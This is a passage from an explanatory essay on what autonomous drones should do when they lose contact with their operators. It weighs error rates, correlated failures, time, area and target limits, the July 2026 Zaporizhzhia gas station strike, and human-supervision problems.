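| 50 percent | 30 | 30 | 1 correct one is worth |

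A commander cannot use this formula to decide whether a weapon that has lost contact should hold its fire, because there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed tank with a destroyed ambulance. The formula does show that the answer can change even if the rule stays the same.

The share of correct choices depends on who is present as well as on the software. Suppose the software recognizes 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 10 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the drones encounter equal numbers of each, and each attacks the first vehicle it classifies as military, 90 percent of their choices are correct. With nine civilian vehicles for every military one, half are correct, so 30 of the same 60 drones attack civilian vehicles. Far from any civilians, the danger is mostly to friendly forces.

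It also matters whether the drones make mistakes independently. If they do, they will make about six on average, and the chance of more than 12 is below 1 percent. But if every drone shares a single flaw, and there is a 10 percent chance that the day's conditions trigger it, then there is a 90 percent chance of no mistakes and a 10 percent chance of 60. The average is still six, but a commander who could accept six scattered mistakes might reasonably refuse a one-in-ten chance of 60 at once.

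A very low error rate can also produce many errors if the weapons face the same risk often enough. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it encounters them. Over millions of encounters in a major war, such weapons would attack their own side hundreds of times.

The harm from a failure varies most of all. In a standoff between nuclear powers, one wrong attack could easily do more harm than 54 correct ones could do good. A country fighting off an invasion might suffer more from giving up the 54 correct attacks than from making the wrong one. Scharre accepts that a weaker military, or one whose state may not survive, could logically take greater risks. But civilians near the target would bear much of that risk without having any part in the decision.

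### Rules between the two extremes

One compromise is to let a drone choose targets for a limited time after it loses contact. The directive already requires time limits on attacks, but this limit would start when the link failed. If a drone that can search for two and a half hours comes across possible targets at a steady rate, a ten-minute limit would remove about 93 percent of those encounters. It would also limit how outdated the operator's information can become. But software would still choose the target during those ten minutes, and it could choose the wrong one even in the first minute.

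A limit on where a weapon may strike still lets its software choose the target within that area. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation which found that operators had directed the drone toward the station, and that its software then picked a particular object, probably propane tanks. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the wreckage apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator. Few area limits would be tighter than one gas station, but this one did not protect the people there and could not correct the operators' decision to send the drone there.

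A rule could forbid a drone that has lost contact from attacking people but still let it attack objects. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* makes this distinction, calling for human control of weapons that target people but not of missile defenses. The military might lose little under such a rule, since Scharre considers the usefulness of fully autonomous anti-personnel weapons questionable at best. Attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot. But attacks on objects can also kill people, as the three deaths at the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia show. The drone would still have to classify the object correctly, and nobody would check whether people were standing next to it.

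Militaries could also set different defaults for different missions. Writers who otherwise disagree about autonomous weapons hold similar views on where they work best. Ramos opposes them in close ground combat but thinks they may work over open ocean, at high altitude or in structured airspace. Horowitz favors developing them, but his rule of thumb is that they are easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest to build and test. A navy might therefore let a drone keep hunting warships in mid-ocean, while an army required its drones over a town to hold their fire. The drone at sea would still choose which ship to attack, and it would need a boundary that ended its permission to attack if the hunt moved toward a harbor full of ferries.

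For some missions, the default could be fail-dangerous. Scharre thinks that limited self-defense may be justified even if a military rules out autonomous attacks. The drone must then determine whether it is under attack. An enemy pilot who flew close to look at it might set off its defenses, so allowing self-defense is a poor rule for a standoff.

Sturdier links reduce the number of drones that need any of these rules. Scharre proposes jam-resistant connections to people in nearby crewed vehicles, who could approve each target over a short-range link that carries little data. In the example, if only 20 drones lost contact instead of 60, 80 could attack without choosing their own targets. The permissive rule produced 94 correct attacks, including those by the 40 drones with working links. A hold-fire rule would match that only if 94 of the 100 drones kept their links, which would be hard under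 heavy jamming. The crews in the nearby vehicles would also be closer to the enemy.

A working link helps only if the person supervising the weapon has time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that people who supervise fast-moving machines often end up approving whatever the machines do, and The Cove argues that supervisors will often intervene too late. Both warnings apply most strongly to weapons that fire unless somebody stops them. A drone that must wait for approval may lose its target if the answer is slow, but it will not attack in the meantime.
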